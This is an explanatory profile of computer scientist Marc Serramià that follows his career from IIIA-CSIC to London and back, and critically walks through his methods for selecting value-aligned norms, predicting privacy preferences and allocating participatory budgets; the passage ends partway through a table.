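# Marc Serramià: career and research, from IIIA-CSIC in Barcelona to City, University of London

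## Who is Marc Serramià, and how did he get from Barcelona to London?

Marc Serramià Amorós is a computer scientist who studies how to choose rules for artificial agents so that agents that obey them act in keeping with human moral values. He trained in Barcelona and began working in London in 2022, first as a postdoctoral researcher at King's College London and then as a lecturer at City, University of London. He has since returned to IIIA-CSIC, the artificial intelligence institute of Spain's national research council, where he did his doctoral research. Its staff directory, *Personal i estudiants*, listed him as a contract researcher in November 2026. Most of his papers give his name as Marc Serramia, without the accent, and his thesis gives it as Marc Serramia Amoros.

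That thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), starts from the observation that lawmakers may well have ethics in mind when they make a rule, but seldom consider moral values explicitly. Researchers who design rules for software had already asked how to construct such rules, how rules emerge in a group without a designer, and how agents learn and adopt them. Serramià instead asked which rules a decision-maker should enact, given a list of possible rules and a view of which values matter most.

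### Agents, norms and values

In an interview for Fundación BBVA's awards catalogue (2023), Serramià gave the everyday example of speed limits, which he said we have because we value drivers' lives more than getting to our destination fast.

If the cars on that road drive themselves, each is an agent, a program that takes in its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. Together they form a multi-agent system, in which several autonomous agents act in a shared environment. Different companies may have built the cars, and the road authority may have no access to their software, but it can still set norms. A norm obliges, permits or prohibits an action in a given situation, such as a ban on driving above 30 kilometres an hour near a school. A duty to drive at 50 or more past the same school would be incompatible with that ban, and a ban on driving above 60 there would be redundant. A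 norm system is a set of norms chosen from a list of candidates, and it is sound if no two of its norms are incompatible or redundant.

A moral value is a criterion for judging actions right or wrong. Judged by the value of safety, for example, speeding past a school is wrong. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) represent each value with two functions so that a computer can use it. One scores how good or bad it is to perform an action in a given context, and the other scores how good or bad it is not to perform it, both on a scale from -1 to 1. In their example of a traffic accident, benevolence gives helping a score of 1 and failing to help a score of -1. Two functions are needed because the scores are not always opposites. Giving a stranger a large sum of money might score high on benevolence, while not giving it might score 0. They also write that, to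 raise welfare, it might be best to spend more on healthcare than on education in a society with many older people, and the reverse in a younger society.

People hold several values at once, and the values can pull in different directions. A value system is therefore a set of values together with a ranking or weighting of their importance. Abia Alonso and colleagues write it as a pair ⟨V, ≽⟩, where V is the set of values and ≽ the preferences among them. On the road, V would contain safety and quick travel, and ≽ would put safety first. (Whether quick travel is a *moral* value is doubtful, but the structure is the same.)

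Value alignment is the degree to which behaviour, or the norms that govern it, serves a given value system. The 30-kilometre limit aligns well with a value system that puts safety first and less well with one that puts quick travel first. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar also use the term for the goal of designing AI systems whose behaviour conforms to a society's moral values and its preferences among them. In both senses, it matters a great deal whose values are chosen, because a norm system can align perfectly with a value system that most people would find repellent.

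Most of Serramià's research focuses on the norms given to agents rather than on how the agents work internally. In his *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios* (2023), a speech of thanks for a research prize, he described the aim as designing norms such that, if intelligent agents respect them, we can be sure the agents will act in line with our values. Even well-chosen norms can't provide this assurance for agents that ignore them.

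### Barcelona

Serramià earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Barcelona, a master's in artificial intelligence at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and a doctorate at the University of Barcelona, according to his City, University of London staff profile as of April 2024. He did his doctoral research at IIIA-CSIC, which was also his first employer.

Maite López-Sánchez taught Serramià during his first degree, and in his thesis acknowledgements he credits her teaching with sparking his interest in AI. She and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar then supervised his final degree project, which made him realise that he wanted to continue in research, and they went on to supervise his doctorate. The three published a paper together on combining opinions in collective reasoning in 2016, five years before his thesis.

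Both supervisors work on multi-agent systems. Rodríguez-Aguilar is a research professor at IIIA-CSIC, the top grade for a scientist at the national research council. López-Sánchez is a full professor, and IIIA-CSIC lists her among the staff of its associated units. Her interests also include participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. In her lightning talk *Towards ethical participatory budgeting*, she asked whether such processes could represent more people than those who take part, and whether ethical values could count in choosing projects. Serramià later published with her on the same question.

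Serramià credits the idea for his thesis, value-aligned norm selection, to Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist and a leading figure in multi-agent systems. The publication list that City, University of London kept for Serramià shows Wooldridge as a co-author from 2017, first on a paper about automating decisions over norm-based regulations, then on two 2018 papers that bring in moral values.

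Stefano Moretti, a researcher in game theory and social choice, contributed his knowledge of ranking functions, which turn a preference ranking of one kind of thing, such as values, into a ranking of another, such as norms or sets of norms. Serramià calls Moretti's insight fundamental for the parts of the thesis that don't use numerical scores. Serramià and his two supervisors had published a first version of that non-numerical approach in 2020, and Moretti joined them as a co-author in 2021. Serramià also singles out a third collaborator, Manel Rodríguez-Soto, now a research fellow at IIIA-CSIC, whose knowledge of the philosophical literature led to the thesis's definition of moral values. In 2022 Rodríguez-Soto was first author of a paper with Serramià and the two supervisors on instilling values in agents through reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. The paper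 is an exception for Serramià, who usually works on the norms alone.

Serramià acknowledges that his thesis was to a considerable extent a group effort. Wooldridge posed the founding question, and Moretti and Rodríguez-Soto contributed important materials for the answer. Serramià used these to state the problem formally and develop one numerical and two non-numerical ways of solving it.

Four projects paid for the research. Collectiveware was funded by Spain's economy ministry and the European regional development fund, and MISMIS was another Spanish national project. AI4EU was part of Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme at the time. The fourth, which Barcelona City Council funded through a foundation of the University of Barcelona, applied AI to Decidim Barcelona, the city's online platform for citizen participation. This project was connected to Serramià's own research,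 since he had published two papers on participatory platforms in 2019, one of which used Decidim as its test case. His later work on public budgets grew out of this work.

He defended his thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection*, on 29 September 2021 in the university's doctoral programme in engineering and applied sciences. It won the best thesis award from the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence.

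### London

In January 2022 Serramià became a research associate at King's College London, where he worked on Secure AI Assistants (SAIS), a project about the voice assistants people use at home and on their phones. According to King's College London's *Dr Marc Serramia Amoros*, he looked for ways to produce norms that make these assistants behave as their users expect, for instance with regard to privacy. The project's members came from different fields, and one of them, Mary Bispham, had come from Oxford with a doctorate on the security of speech interfaces, according to King's College London's *Faculty and Research Staff*.

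His main co-authors at King's were Natalia Criado and Michael Luck. Criado's field was close to Serramià's. REPHRAIN, a British research centre for online privacy and safety, introduces her as an expert in computational norms and normative multi-agent systems who also applies AI to cyber security and privacy. Luck was the founding director and Criado the founding co-director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's shares with Imperial College London, according to the centre's *People* page.

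Serramià had already worked with Criado, who co-authored one of the 2019 papers on participatory platforms more than two years before he took up the post. After the move, the setting of his work shifted from a society choosing its laws to a household living with a device. His method changed much less, because the output in both cases is a set of norms for an artificial agent to follow. Between 2022 and 2024, he published three papers with Criado and Luck on predicting users' preferences and reconciling those of several users. William Seymour co-authored one of them.

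In September 2023 he moved across London to City, University of London, as a lecturer in computer science, the usual entry grade for a permanent academic career in Britain. He joined CitAI, the university's Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the university describes CitAI as a team of 12 academics and researchers in the computer science department. They worked on new AI techniques, explainable AI and artificial general intelligence, and were also interested in the technology's legal, ethical and social effects.

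A month into the job, Serramià was in Spain to collect one of six 2023 awards given by the Sociedad Científica Informática de España (SCIE), the country's scientific society for computing, and the BBVA Foundation. The annual awards recognise young computer scientists for innovative doctoral work. Mario Piattini Velthuis of the University of Castilla-La Mancha chaired the ten-member jury. According to FIB-UPC's *Marc Serramià awarded in the SCIE and BBVA Foundation Research Awards 2023* (2023), it honoured Serramià for contributions to multi-agent systems and AI ethics, particularly techniques to keep the behaviour of such systems "consistent with human values and social norms". His was the only award for work on ethics; the other five went to work on supercomputing, the measurement of economic efficiency, computer graphics, software testing and chip design. The prize is good evidence that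 senior computer scientists in Spain thought highly of his thesis, but it doesn't show that anyone had used his methods, and the jury didn't claim this in its published reason.

In 2024 City merged with St George's, University of London, which specialised in medicine and health, to form City St George's, University of London. Quadir reported in *Unveiling CitAI City St Georges* that CitAI relaunched in October that year as a hub for AI research across the whole institution, under its director Eduardo Alonso. Serramià, still a lecturer, was one of 15 co-ordinators, alongside a cardiologist, a specialist in radiography, an intellectual property lawyer and an insurance scholar.

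### The return to Barcelona

Profiles that still call Serramià a lecturer at City are out of date. By August 2025, when *Finding Our Moral Values* was presented at a workshop on democracy and AI in Montreal, he gave his affiliation as IIIA-CSIC, while his two co-authors gave City St George's. He must therefore have changed jobs in the ten months after the CitAI relaunch. IIIA-CSIC's *Personal y estudiantes* page listed him as a contract researcher in December 2025 and still did eleven months later. By July 2026, the staff list on the *Computer Science* page of City St George's, University of London no longer included him.

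The European Union's Recovery and Resilience Facility, the fund for rebuilding economies after the pandemic, pays for his new contract. The money reaches the institute through Red.es, a Spanish public body, under a programme to attract and retain talent. IIIA-CSIC has separate titles for its tenured scientists, so the post does not appear to be permanent. Barcelona City Council, which helped to fund his thesis, also helped to fund the 2025 paper through the same university foundation.

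Serramià still had a link to London in April 2026, when Víctor Abia Alonso listed him and Eduardo Alonso on his personal page, *About*, as his doctoral supervisors at City St George's, University of London. Abia Alonso gave his research centre as CitAI, although the university had held its *Artificial Intelligence Research Centre Launch Event* in November 2025, with Tillman Weyde as the new centre's interim director. Abia Alonso has worked on combining many people's value systems into one, as Serramià has. Unlike Serramià's work on norms, his current research uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, to extract representations of moral values that a computer can process.

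## How can a set of norms be chosen to fit a society's moral values?

Serramià's 2017 paper with Wooldridge considered only how the candidate norms relate to one another and what they would cost to put in place. Two papers brought in moral values in 2018. One proposed them as a further criterion, and the other turned the choice into an optimisation problem. Serramià and his co-authors presented the fullest version of the numerical method for value-aligned norm selection in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023). The method picks, from a list of candidate norms, the sound norm system that best serves a given value system.

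### Scoring the norms

Norms regulate actions, so the method begins with the decision-maker scoring each action twice against each value, once for performing it (α⁺) and once for skipping it (α⁻). The product of the two scores can't be above zero, so performing and skipping the same action can't both be praiseworthy under the same value.

In the paper's running example, agents walk from one place to another and sometimes find litter in front of them. They can clean it up, or kick it aside and carry on. The two values are civility and timeliness. Cleaning up litter in the way scores 0.8 for civility and -0.5 for timeliness. Not cleaning it up scores 0 for civility, because the litter isn't the agent's own, and 0.5 for timeliness. Cleaning up all the litter in sight scores 1 for civility and -1 for timeliness, and not doing so scores 0 for civility and 1 for timeliness. Kicking litter aside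 scores -1 for civility, because it could spill the litter or hurt somebody, and 1 for timeliness. Not kicking it scores 1 for civility and -1 for timeliness.

A norm promotion function then scores how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. The authors require any such function to be coherent. If permitting an action promotes a value, for instance, prohibiting that action can't promote it too. The function they propose is linear:

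- obligation: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- permission: ε × (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- prohibition: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

The decision-maker sets ε between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions have no weight, and at 1 they have as much weight as obligations. The litter example sets ε to 1.

The ranking of values also has to become numbers, which the authors call relevance. In their formula the lowest rank gets 1, and each higher rank gets one more than the sum of the ranks below it, so three ranks get 1, 2 and 4. With civility above timeliness, civility gets 2 and timeliness 1. To find a norm's alignment score, multiply its promotion of each value by that value's relevance and add up the results. For a set of norms Ω, add up the scores of its members:

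va(Ω) = Σₙ Σᵥ π(v, n) × r(v)

Here π(v, n) is the promotion of value v by norm n, and r(v) is the relevance of v. A norm obliging agents to clean up litter in their way scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The table gives all three candidate norms, with the ranking in both orders.

| Norm | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Score with civility first | Score with timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
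| Oblige agents to clean litter in their way | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 | -0.6 |
| Oblige agents to clean all litter they see | 0.5 | -1 | 0 | -1.5 |
| Permit agents to kick litter aside | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 |

The last step is a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each norm has a variable x, which is 1 if the norm is chosen and 0 if it isn't. The solver maximises the total score, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that are incompatible or redundant. In the litter example, permitting agents to kick litter is incompatible with obliging them to clean it, and the duty to clean everything makes the narrower duty redundant, so the solver can choose at most one of the three norms. If civility ranks first, it maximises 0.3x₁ + 0x₂ − x₃ and chooses the duty to clean up litter in the way. If timeliness ranks first, it maximises −0.6x₁ − 1.5x₂ + x₃ and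 chooses the permission to kick. The judgements about each action are the same in both cases, and only the ranking of the two values differs.

The choice of norms depends on how much more relevant one value is than another, as well as on how the values are ranked. The duty to clean up litter that is in the way has a positive score only if civility has more than 1.25 times the relevance of timeliness. At 1.2 times, all three norms score below zero and the solver picks none of them, although civility still ranks first. Above five times, the solver picks the duty to clean everything. The authors acknowledge that there is no universal relevance function, so a decision-maker who supplies only a ranking leaves part of the decision to a formula.

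It's also doubtful whether the winning norm should be compulsory. In his thesis, Serramia Amoros discusses supererogatory actions, which are good to perform but not bad to skip, such as giving to charity. He includes picking up litter, which he says we would hardly expect to be a duty. He offers a second promotion function, which lowers the score for requiring a good action when skipping it does little harm. In the thesis's version of the litter problem, with civility ranked first, this function bans throwing litter aside and permits taking it to the bin. *Encoding Ethics* uses only the linear function, which produces a duty to clean.

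### Three European countries

Serramia and his co-authors tried the method on 2017 answers from the European Values Study, which has surveyed Europeans' values every nine years since 1981. They imagined policy-makers in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic deciding whether to permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and divorce when it is justified. They considered two values, religion and permissiveness.

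They split each country's respondents into those who called religion important in their lives and those who did not, and used each group's share as the relevance of the corresponding value. They based the action scores on how strongly respondents agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and on how justifiable respondents considered divorce, rescaling the answers to run from -1 to 1.

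| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share calling religion important | 31% | 72% | 22% |
| Adoption, religious respondents | 0.44 | -0.64 | -0.09 |
| Adoption, other respondents | 0.61 | -0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, religious respondents | 0.56 | -0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, other respondents | 0.76 | -0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | -0.62 | 0.07 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | -0.29 | 0.25 |

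Each prohibition's score is the negative of the matching permission's score. The program therefore permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibits both in Albania.

These results depend on large simplifications. Serramià and his co-authors assume that people who call religion important rank it above permissiveness, and that everyone else does the opposite. They use religious respondents' opinions as the scores for religion and everyone else's as the scores for permissiveness. They also use an opinion about parenting in place of one about adoption. The survey didn't ask about *not* adopting or *not* divorcing, so they set α⁻ to −α⁺. They call the exercise a proof of concept and say the general method would still apply if some of these assumptions had to change.

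That seems right, but under these assumptions the values add very little. If each action score is a group's average answer, weighting the scores by group size gives the average answer of everyone surveyed. A policy-maker could get the same recommendations from two survey averages without mentioning religion or permissiveness.

The ranking also matters little here. Both groups approve of both actions in Sweden and disapprove of both in Albania, so either ranking leads to the same norms in those countries. The groups disagree only about adoption in the Czech Republic, where swapping the two weights would change the score from 0.07 to about -0.04 and turn the permission into a prohibition.

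The program does not protect homosexual couples in Albania from a majority that disapproves of them, unless the decision-maker leaves the prohibition off the list of candidate norms.

### How long it takes to solve

Anyone can find the best set by hand when there are three or four norms, but with thousands it might be impossible even for a computer. This is because the problem is NP-hard, as Serramia Amoros proves, which means no known algorithm is fast on every case. He therefore generated random problems and timed how long CPLEX, a commercial solver, took to solve them on a desktop processor.

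He first fixed the number of norms at 500 and generated 10,000 problems, varying how many pairs of norms were related and how many of those relations were incompatibilities. CPLEX solved the vast majority in under a second. In the hardest problems, about 10% of pairs were related, mostly by incompatibility, and some of these problems took ten seconds or more. Serramià attributes the difficulty to having so few relations, which still give the solver many constraints to check but don't let it discard many sets of norms.

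He then increased the number of norms in steps of 500. At 5,000 norms, low-difficulty problems took less than ten seconds and medium-difficulty ones less than a minute. Solving times for the hardest type grew exponentially, and he reports results only up to 3,000 norms because larger problems exceeded his one-hour limit. Solving time is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a city council or a hospital choosing among a few dozen rules. However, these were random problems, and real sets of norms may conflict in different patterns.

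### Rankings in place of numbers

Getting the numbers is a bigger obstacle. The decision-maker has to supply the candidate norms, the relations between them and two scores for every action under every value. It isn't clear why cleaning up litter should score 0.8 for civility, but at 0.4 the winning norm would fall to -0.1 and drop out of the chosen set. In *Encoding Ethics*, Serramià and his co-authors concede that it may not be possible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They also assume that the society's value system is already known, and cite other research on how to find it.

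Serramia Amoros raises a second problem, which would remain even if the numbers were perfect. Adding up scores rewards quantity, so many mediocre norms can outscore one excellent norm that is incompatible with them. He wants the excellent norm to be chosen however many mediocre ones there are.

His alternative needs only a ranking of the values and a list of which norms promote which values. It first turns the ranking of values into a ranking of norms using lex-cel, a method that Bernardi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Lex-cel ranks norms by how many of the top-ranked values each promotes, and uses lower-ranked values, one rank at a time, only to break ties. Anti-lex-cel, which Serramià and his co-authors devised, then turns the ranking of norms into a ranking of *sets* of norms. The set with more norms from the top rank comes first, and lower ranks again serve only to break ties. The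 chosen set is the highest-ranked one that is sound.

An example from the thesis has four norms and three values, with v₁ ranked above v₂ and v₃, which are tied. Norm n₁ promotes all three values, n₂ only v₁, n₃ only v₂ and n₄ only v₃. Counting the values each norm promotes at each rank, highest rank first, gives (1, 2) for n₁, (1, 0) for n₂ and (0, 1) for both n₃ and n₄. Lex-cel therefore ranks n₁ first, n₂ second, and n₃ and n₄ joint third. Anti-lex-cel then ranks the set {n₁, n₂} above {n₃, n₄}. It also ranks {n₁, n₂, n₃} above {n₁, n₂}, because adding a useful norm improves a set.

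Now suppose n₁ is incompatible with the other three norms. Anti-lex-cel still prefers n₁ alone to the other three together. Under the numerical method, with every promotion set at 1, the two options would tie at 4 points each, and adding a fifth norm that promotes only v₃ to the other three would give them a higher score than n₁.

Ranking every possible set would be slow, since n norms have 2ⁿ subsets. Serramià instead uses another binary integer program, which he proves gives the same answer.

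This version records only whether a norm promotes a value, not whether it harms one. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no relation with labels such as high promotion, promotion, neutral, demotion and high demotion. Its method, multi-criteria lex-cel, starts with the top-ranked values. At each strength, from strongest to weakest, it subtracts the number of demotions from the number of promotions, then compares norms in the same dictionary fashion. The method discards any norm that ranks no higher than an imaginary norm with no effect on any value, and passes the rest to anti-lex-cel.

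They compare the three methods on a hospital's admission rules. The right to life ranks above austerity, and the four candidate norms are to admit everybody, to admit the young, to deny everybody and to deny the elderly. Each method makes a different choice:

- The numerical method gives 0.6 to admitting the young and 0.5 to admitting everybody. The two are redundant together, so it picks the rule for the young and leaves the elderly without one.
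- The yes-or-no ranking method admits the young and denies the elderly, because denying the elderly promotes austerity and the method can't see what it does to the right to life.
- The graded method admits everybody, since that norm strongly promotes the top-ranked value.

(The paper's printed scores for the two denials, -1.5 and -1.2, seem to contain a sign error. Its own inputs give -0.5 and -0.4, which doesn't affect the choice.)

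The example makes a good case for recording harm but a weaker one against using numbers, because the authors chose the numbers themselves. In their table, admitting the young promotes the right to life by 0.7. With any value below 0.6, the numerical method would also have admitted everybody.

The graded method also has a drawback that this example does not show. Austerity can only break ties, so the smallest labelled gain for the right to life outweighs any loss to austerity. This is a poor way to decide for a hospital that could run out of money. Serramia and colleagues intend this strictness to rule out trade-offs between labels of different strengths, and they accept that whether such a hierarchy is suitable depends on the application. Choosing between the two methods is therefore partly a moral decision about whether enough of a lesser value can make up for a loss in a greater one.

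### Joint effects and outcomes

Both methods judge norms one at a time, so they don't account for how norms interact. In the thesis's version of the litter problem, with civility ranked first, obliging agents to take litter to the bin scores -0.5. Adding a ban on throwing litter aside raises the combined score to 0.1. But an agent that takes the litter to the bin can't also throw it aside, so the ban changes nothing for agents that obey the duty. The soundness constraints don't address this, because they cover only norms that are incompatible or where one is a more general version of the other. Anti-lex-cel also counts norms separately, so it has the same weakness.

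An alternative is to judge norms by the states of the world they lead to. Serramia Amoros describes two papers that do this, by Sierra and colleagues (2019) and by Montes and Sierra (2021). The 2019 paper treats values as preferences over states and measures a norm's alignment by how far it moves the society towards preferred states. The 2021 paper uses alignment to set the parameters of norms, which could include the number in a speed limit.

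In principle, this approach can deal with joint effects, because a whole set of norms can be tested together in a model of the society. It can also reveal side effects. For example, a duty to clean up litter could make the streets dirtier if other agents then drop more of it, but Serramià's method would still give the duty 0.3. The disadvantage is that this approach requires a model of how agents will behave, and a bad model will lead to bad norms. Serramià's method needs no such model, so it is easier to use when behaviour is hard to predict.

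In his thesis, Serramià objects to frameworks in which values gain or lose through changes of state, because they can't capture the effect of not acting. For example, an agent that walks past injured people has changed nothing, yet it has failed to show solidarity. I don't think this objection rules out judging outcomes.

Leaving the injured untreated also leads to a state, and it is a worse state than helping them leads to, so a method that compares the two paths can take the omission into account.

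### When values change

A small change of opinion can reverse the method's recommendation. In the Czech data, permitting adoption scores only 0.07, so if the average answer moved by about 0.15 of a point on the survey's five-point scale, the program would recommend prohibition instead. The program cannot recommend a norm weakly, and it does not consider the burden that repeated changes in the law place on a society.

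*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats change as the central problem in systems of people, organisations and the software agents that act for them. Such a system is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues expect any equilibrium to be temporary, because members come and go and both values and norms evolve. Values and norms also influence each other. People who lose confidence in an organisation's ability to protect something they value may stop following its norms, while a norm that people adopt quickly may change what they value.

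They therefore want two processes: norm revision by the organisation, and value reflection, in which members reconsider their own priorities. They warn that if only the norms change, an organisation may end up fitting its rules to passing or idiosyncratic demands. Serramià's method changes only the norms and takes the values as given. A decision-maker can run it again after each new survey, but it can't represent how earlier norms affect later answers. In *Encoding Ethics*, Serramià and his co-authors partly concede the point, writing that where norms or values emerge on their own, their contribution is limited to measuring how well the two align.

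Ajmeri and colleagues offer a research agenda with no algorithm or experiment, so there is nothing yet to test against Serramià's results. They call for several tools, including optimisation methods that propose changes to norms to reduce misalignment. Serramià's program could be a starting point for such a method, although they cite none of the papers he led. It would need a way to leave a norm unchanged when the gain from changing it is small. The 2017 paper already provided part of this by counting the cost of putting norms in place.

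## How does his work find out and combine what people value?

Serramià's method for choosing norms needs a value system as input but does not specify where it comes from. A city council or a smart speaker manufacturer seldom has a list of what its citizens or customers value, let alone a weighted one. Since 2019, much of Serramià's work has been about how to obtain this input, first for the residents of a city, and later for users of smart devices and for whole countries.

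### Users and their devices

A voice assistant handles recordings, contacts and purchases, and users differ over who should receive such data. The usual way to learn their preferences is to ask them. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023) argue in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* that this works badly because many people click whatever makes the question disappear. They cite Kretschmer and colleagues, who found that users ignore cookie banners 70% of the time and click on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. Similarly, someone who asks for the weather may grant access to their contacts just to hear the forecast.

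Their alternative is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers liked. Each user's preferences form a list of numbers, one for each action the device might take, with gaps where the preference is unknown. The system finds other users with similar known numbers and uses their preferences to fill the gaps. A clearly negative prediction becomes a norm that prohibits the action, and a roughly neutral one produces no norm. If the prediction is uncertain or the context is sensitive, the device asks the user.

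This approach predicts users' preferences without finding out or modelling the values behind them, because Serramia and colleagues expect users with similar morals to give similar answers. This makes the system easy to move to a new device, but it can't distinguish a user who objects to sharing on principle from one who distrusts a particular company.

The proposal, which dates from a 2022 conference, had no experiments. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, supplied them. Preferences run from -1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval), and the separation between two users is the sum of their differences over the items where the system knows both answers:

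sep(u, u′) = Σₓ |p(u, x) − p(u′, x)|

Suppose a user objects to sharing data with the assistant's manufacturer (-1). A second user also objects (-1) and a third approves (1), so their distances from the first user are 0 and 2. If the system uses only the closest user, it copies the second user's view on sharing data with outside developers. That view is -1, so the system prohibits the sharing. With more users, it averages the views of the closest few.

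The test data came from a survey by Abdi and colleagues, in which 1,737 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was to share 15 types of data in various circumstances. The survey had 825 questions, of which each person answered about 170. Serramià and his co-authors picked 347 people at random, hid a fifth of their answers and predicted these from the answers of at least five similar participants. To imitate a system with incomplete data, they used only 40% of the answers to measure similarity. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale.

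| Prediction based on | All 347 test participants | The 100 participants with the most varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The average of everyone surveyed | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Random guesses | 1.61 | 1.88 |

Compared with using a single default for everyone, personal predictions cut the error by more than 40%, even for the people hardest to predict. A different measure of similarity might improve them further. Because the separation is a sum, a participant who has only five questions in common with the user has fewer chances to differ than one who has fifty, and can look more similar than they are.

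Serramià and colleagues then had 47 new participants each rate three predicted norms and three random ones. The predicted norms were rated significantly higher, but closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' average rating and full marks. The researchers argue that even people's real preferences would probably not get full marks, since ratings vary and participants bring in outside considerations. The bigger weakness is the comparison with random norms, because a manufacturer could already set its defaults to the average preference. The study doesn't show that users would like the norms predicted for them better than those defaults.

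Turning the predicted number into a norm also requires deciding how cautious to be. In one version, the thresholds depend on the system's confidence c, a number from 0 to 1 that mostly reflects how much the similar users agree. The system prohibits an action if the prediction is −1 + c/3 or lower, and permits it at 1 − 2c/3 or higher. At full confidence, a prediction of 0.4 is enough to permit sharing but −0.4 isn't enough to prohibit it, although a privacy tool would be safer if it prohibited sharing more readily than it permitted it.

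The survey participants weren't busy with something else, but a real device would have to build its profiles partly from the hurried clicks that Serramià and his co-authors distrust. Collaborative filtering could then pass one user's careless yes on to similar users.

The 2023 method assumes that each device has one user, which isn't true of a speaker in a family kitchen. *Multi-user norm consensus* (Serramia Amoros, Criado and Luck, 2024) deals with devices that have several users, from care robots to smart assistants. Such a group may have no well-defined collective preference, or its members' individual preferences may not reveal one, especially where circumstances change fast. Serramia and colleagues therefore look directly for consensus norms, using optimisation to cover as much as possible of what the users want with as few norms as possible. A few norms can cover many preferences,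 since Abdi and colleagues had reduced more than 800 privacy preferences to 17 norms. Optimisation can't remove a direct disagreement, though. If one parent wants the speaker to send recordings to the manufacturer and the other doesn't, any norm that settles the matter goes against one of them.

### Residents and city budgets

In participatory budgeting, cities commonly fund proposals in order of votes, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. A popular but expensive proposal can then crowd out several cheaper ones with more votes combined. Serramià first worked on this problem in *Optimising participatory budget allocation*, his 2019 paper on Decidim. According to the publication list of City, University of London, his other 2019 paper dealt with ways to aggregate citizens' support on participatory platforms, and a 2021 chapter used aggregated support to improve online debates.

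In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) use moral values as well as votes to choose which proposals to fund. Their program looks for a set of proposals that fits the budget, contains no incompatible or redundant pairs, and has high totals for both votes and value alignment. It scores a proposal's alignment in the same way as a norm's.

Usually no single set has both the most votes and the highest alignment. The program therefore finds the Pareto front, which consists of the sets where any gain in one would mean a loss in the other, and picks from it using a rule from bargaining theory. The Nash rule takes the set with the largest product of votes and alignment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes the set that comes closest to giving both the same share of their maximum.

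The values are the government's, which Serramià and his co-authors inferred from Barcelona's spending, assuming that a city spends most on what it values most. This gives social welfare a weight of 0.195, equality 0.190, security 0.181 and ecology 0.119, but sport only 0.014 and healthcare 0.012. A proposal promotes a value fully if it belongs to the matching category, and otherwise not at all. A proposal to renew the plants and the children's area in one district counts towards ecology and equality, so it scores 0.309. A proposal to refurbish a sports ground there scores 0.014, although it received more votes.

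They tested this on Barcelona's 2020–2023 process, in which about 40,000 people helped allocate €30 million across ten districts, and on Warsaw's 2021 process. The figures below are averages across the districts and, for Warsaw, the city-wide budget.

| City and rule | Share of the maximum votes | Share of the maximum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, Nash | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Barcelona, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 96.7% | 97.3% |
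| Warsaw, Nash | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Warsaw, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Taking values into account therefore loses around 2% or 3% of the votes on average, and about 10% in the worst case, Barcelona's Sants district under the second rule. The loss is small partly because no proposal can score below zero on any value. The vote and value totals both rise with each extra project, so a set that does well on one tends to do well on the other.

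The Sants results also show that optimising the selection matters much more here than considering values. The city's procedure funded five proposals there, with 60% of the votes and 24% of the alignment that an optimal set could have had. Maximising votes alone would have raised the alignment to 87%. The Nash rule raises it to 91% by replacing a superblock (2,004 votes) with a pedestrianisation scheme (1,626 votes). But the optimiser gets these totals by funding eleven mostly cheaper projects and dropping the sports ground, the second most popular proposal. Its supporters may not see this as a gain in what the paper calls citizen satisfaction.

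Spending is also a rough guide to values. A city may spend little on healthcare because another level of government runs the hospitals. Serramià and colleagues argue that counting the government's values is legitimate because voters elected it, while turnout in participatory budgeting is usually between 1% and 15%. That is a fair point, but participatory budgeting typically controls only 1% to 10% of a government's budget, and elected politicians already decide on the rest.

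Abia Alonso and colleagues later wrote that the compromise highly satisfies both participants and non-participants. The experiments can't support this, because they used the city's accounts and included no evidence of what non-participants want. Finding that out would require collecting and combining the value systems of a representative group of residents.

### Many value systems into one

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, provide a way to do the combining. Serramià and both his doctoral supervisors were among the co-authors. Their method for value system aggregation looks for the value system that is closest to everyone's, with a parameter p that sets how much outlying views count. For a single number, such as the weight people give to a value, it finds the x that minimises

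(Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is person i's number and wᵢ that person's influence. The method does this once for people's judgements of actions under each value and once for their preferences among the values. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that both are forms of ℓp-regression, a standard problem for which an algorithm exists that works for any p.

Suppose three people with equal influence give a value weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0.

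| p | Result | Sum of the three distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 0.3, the median | 0.8 | 0.7 |
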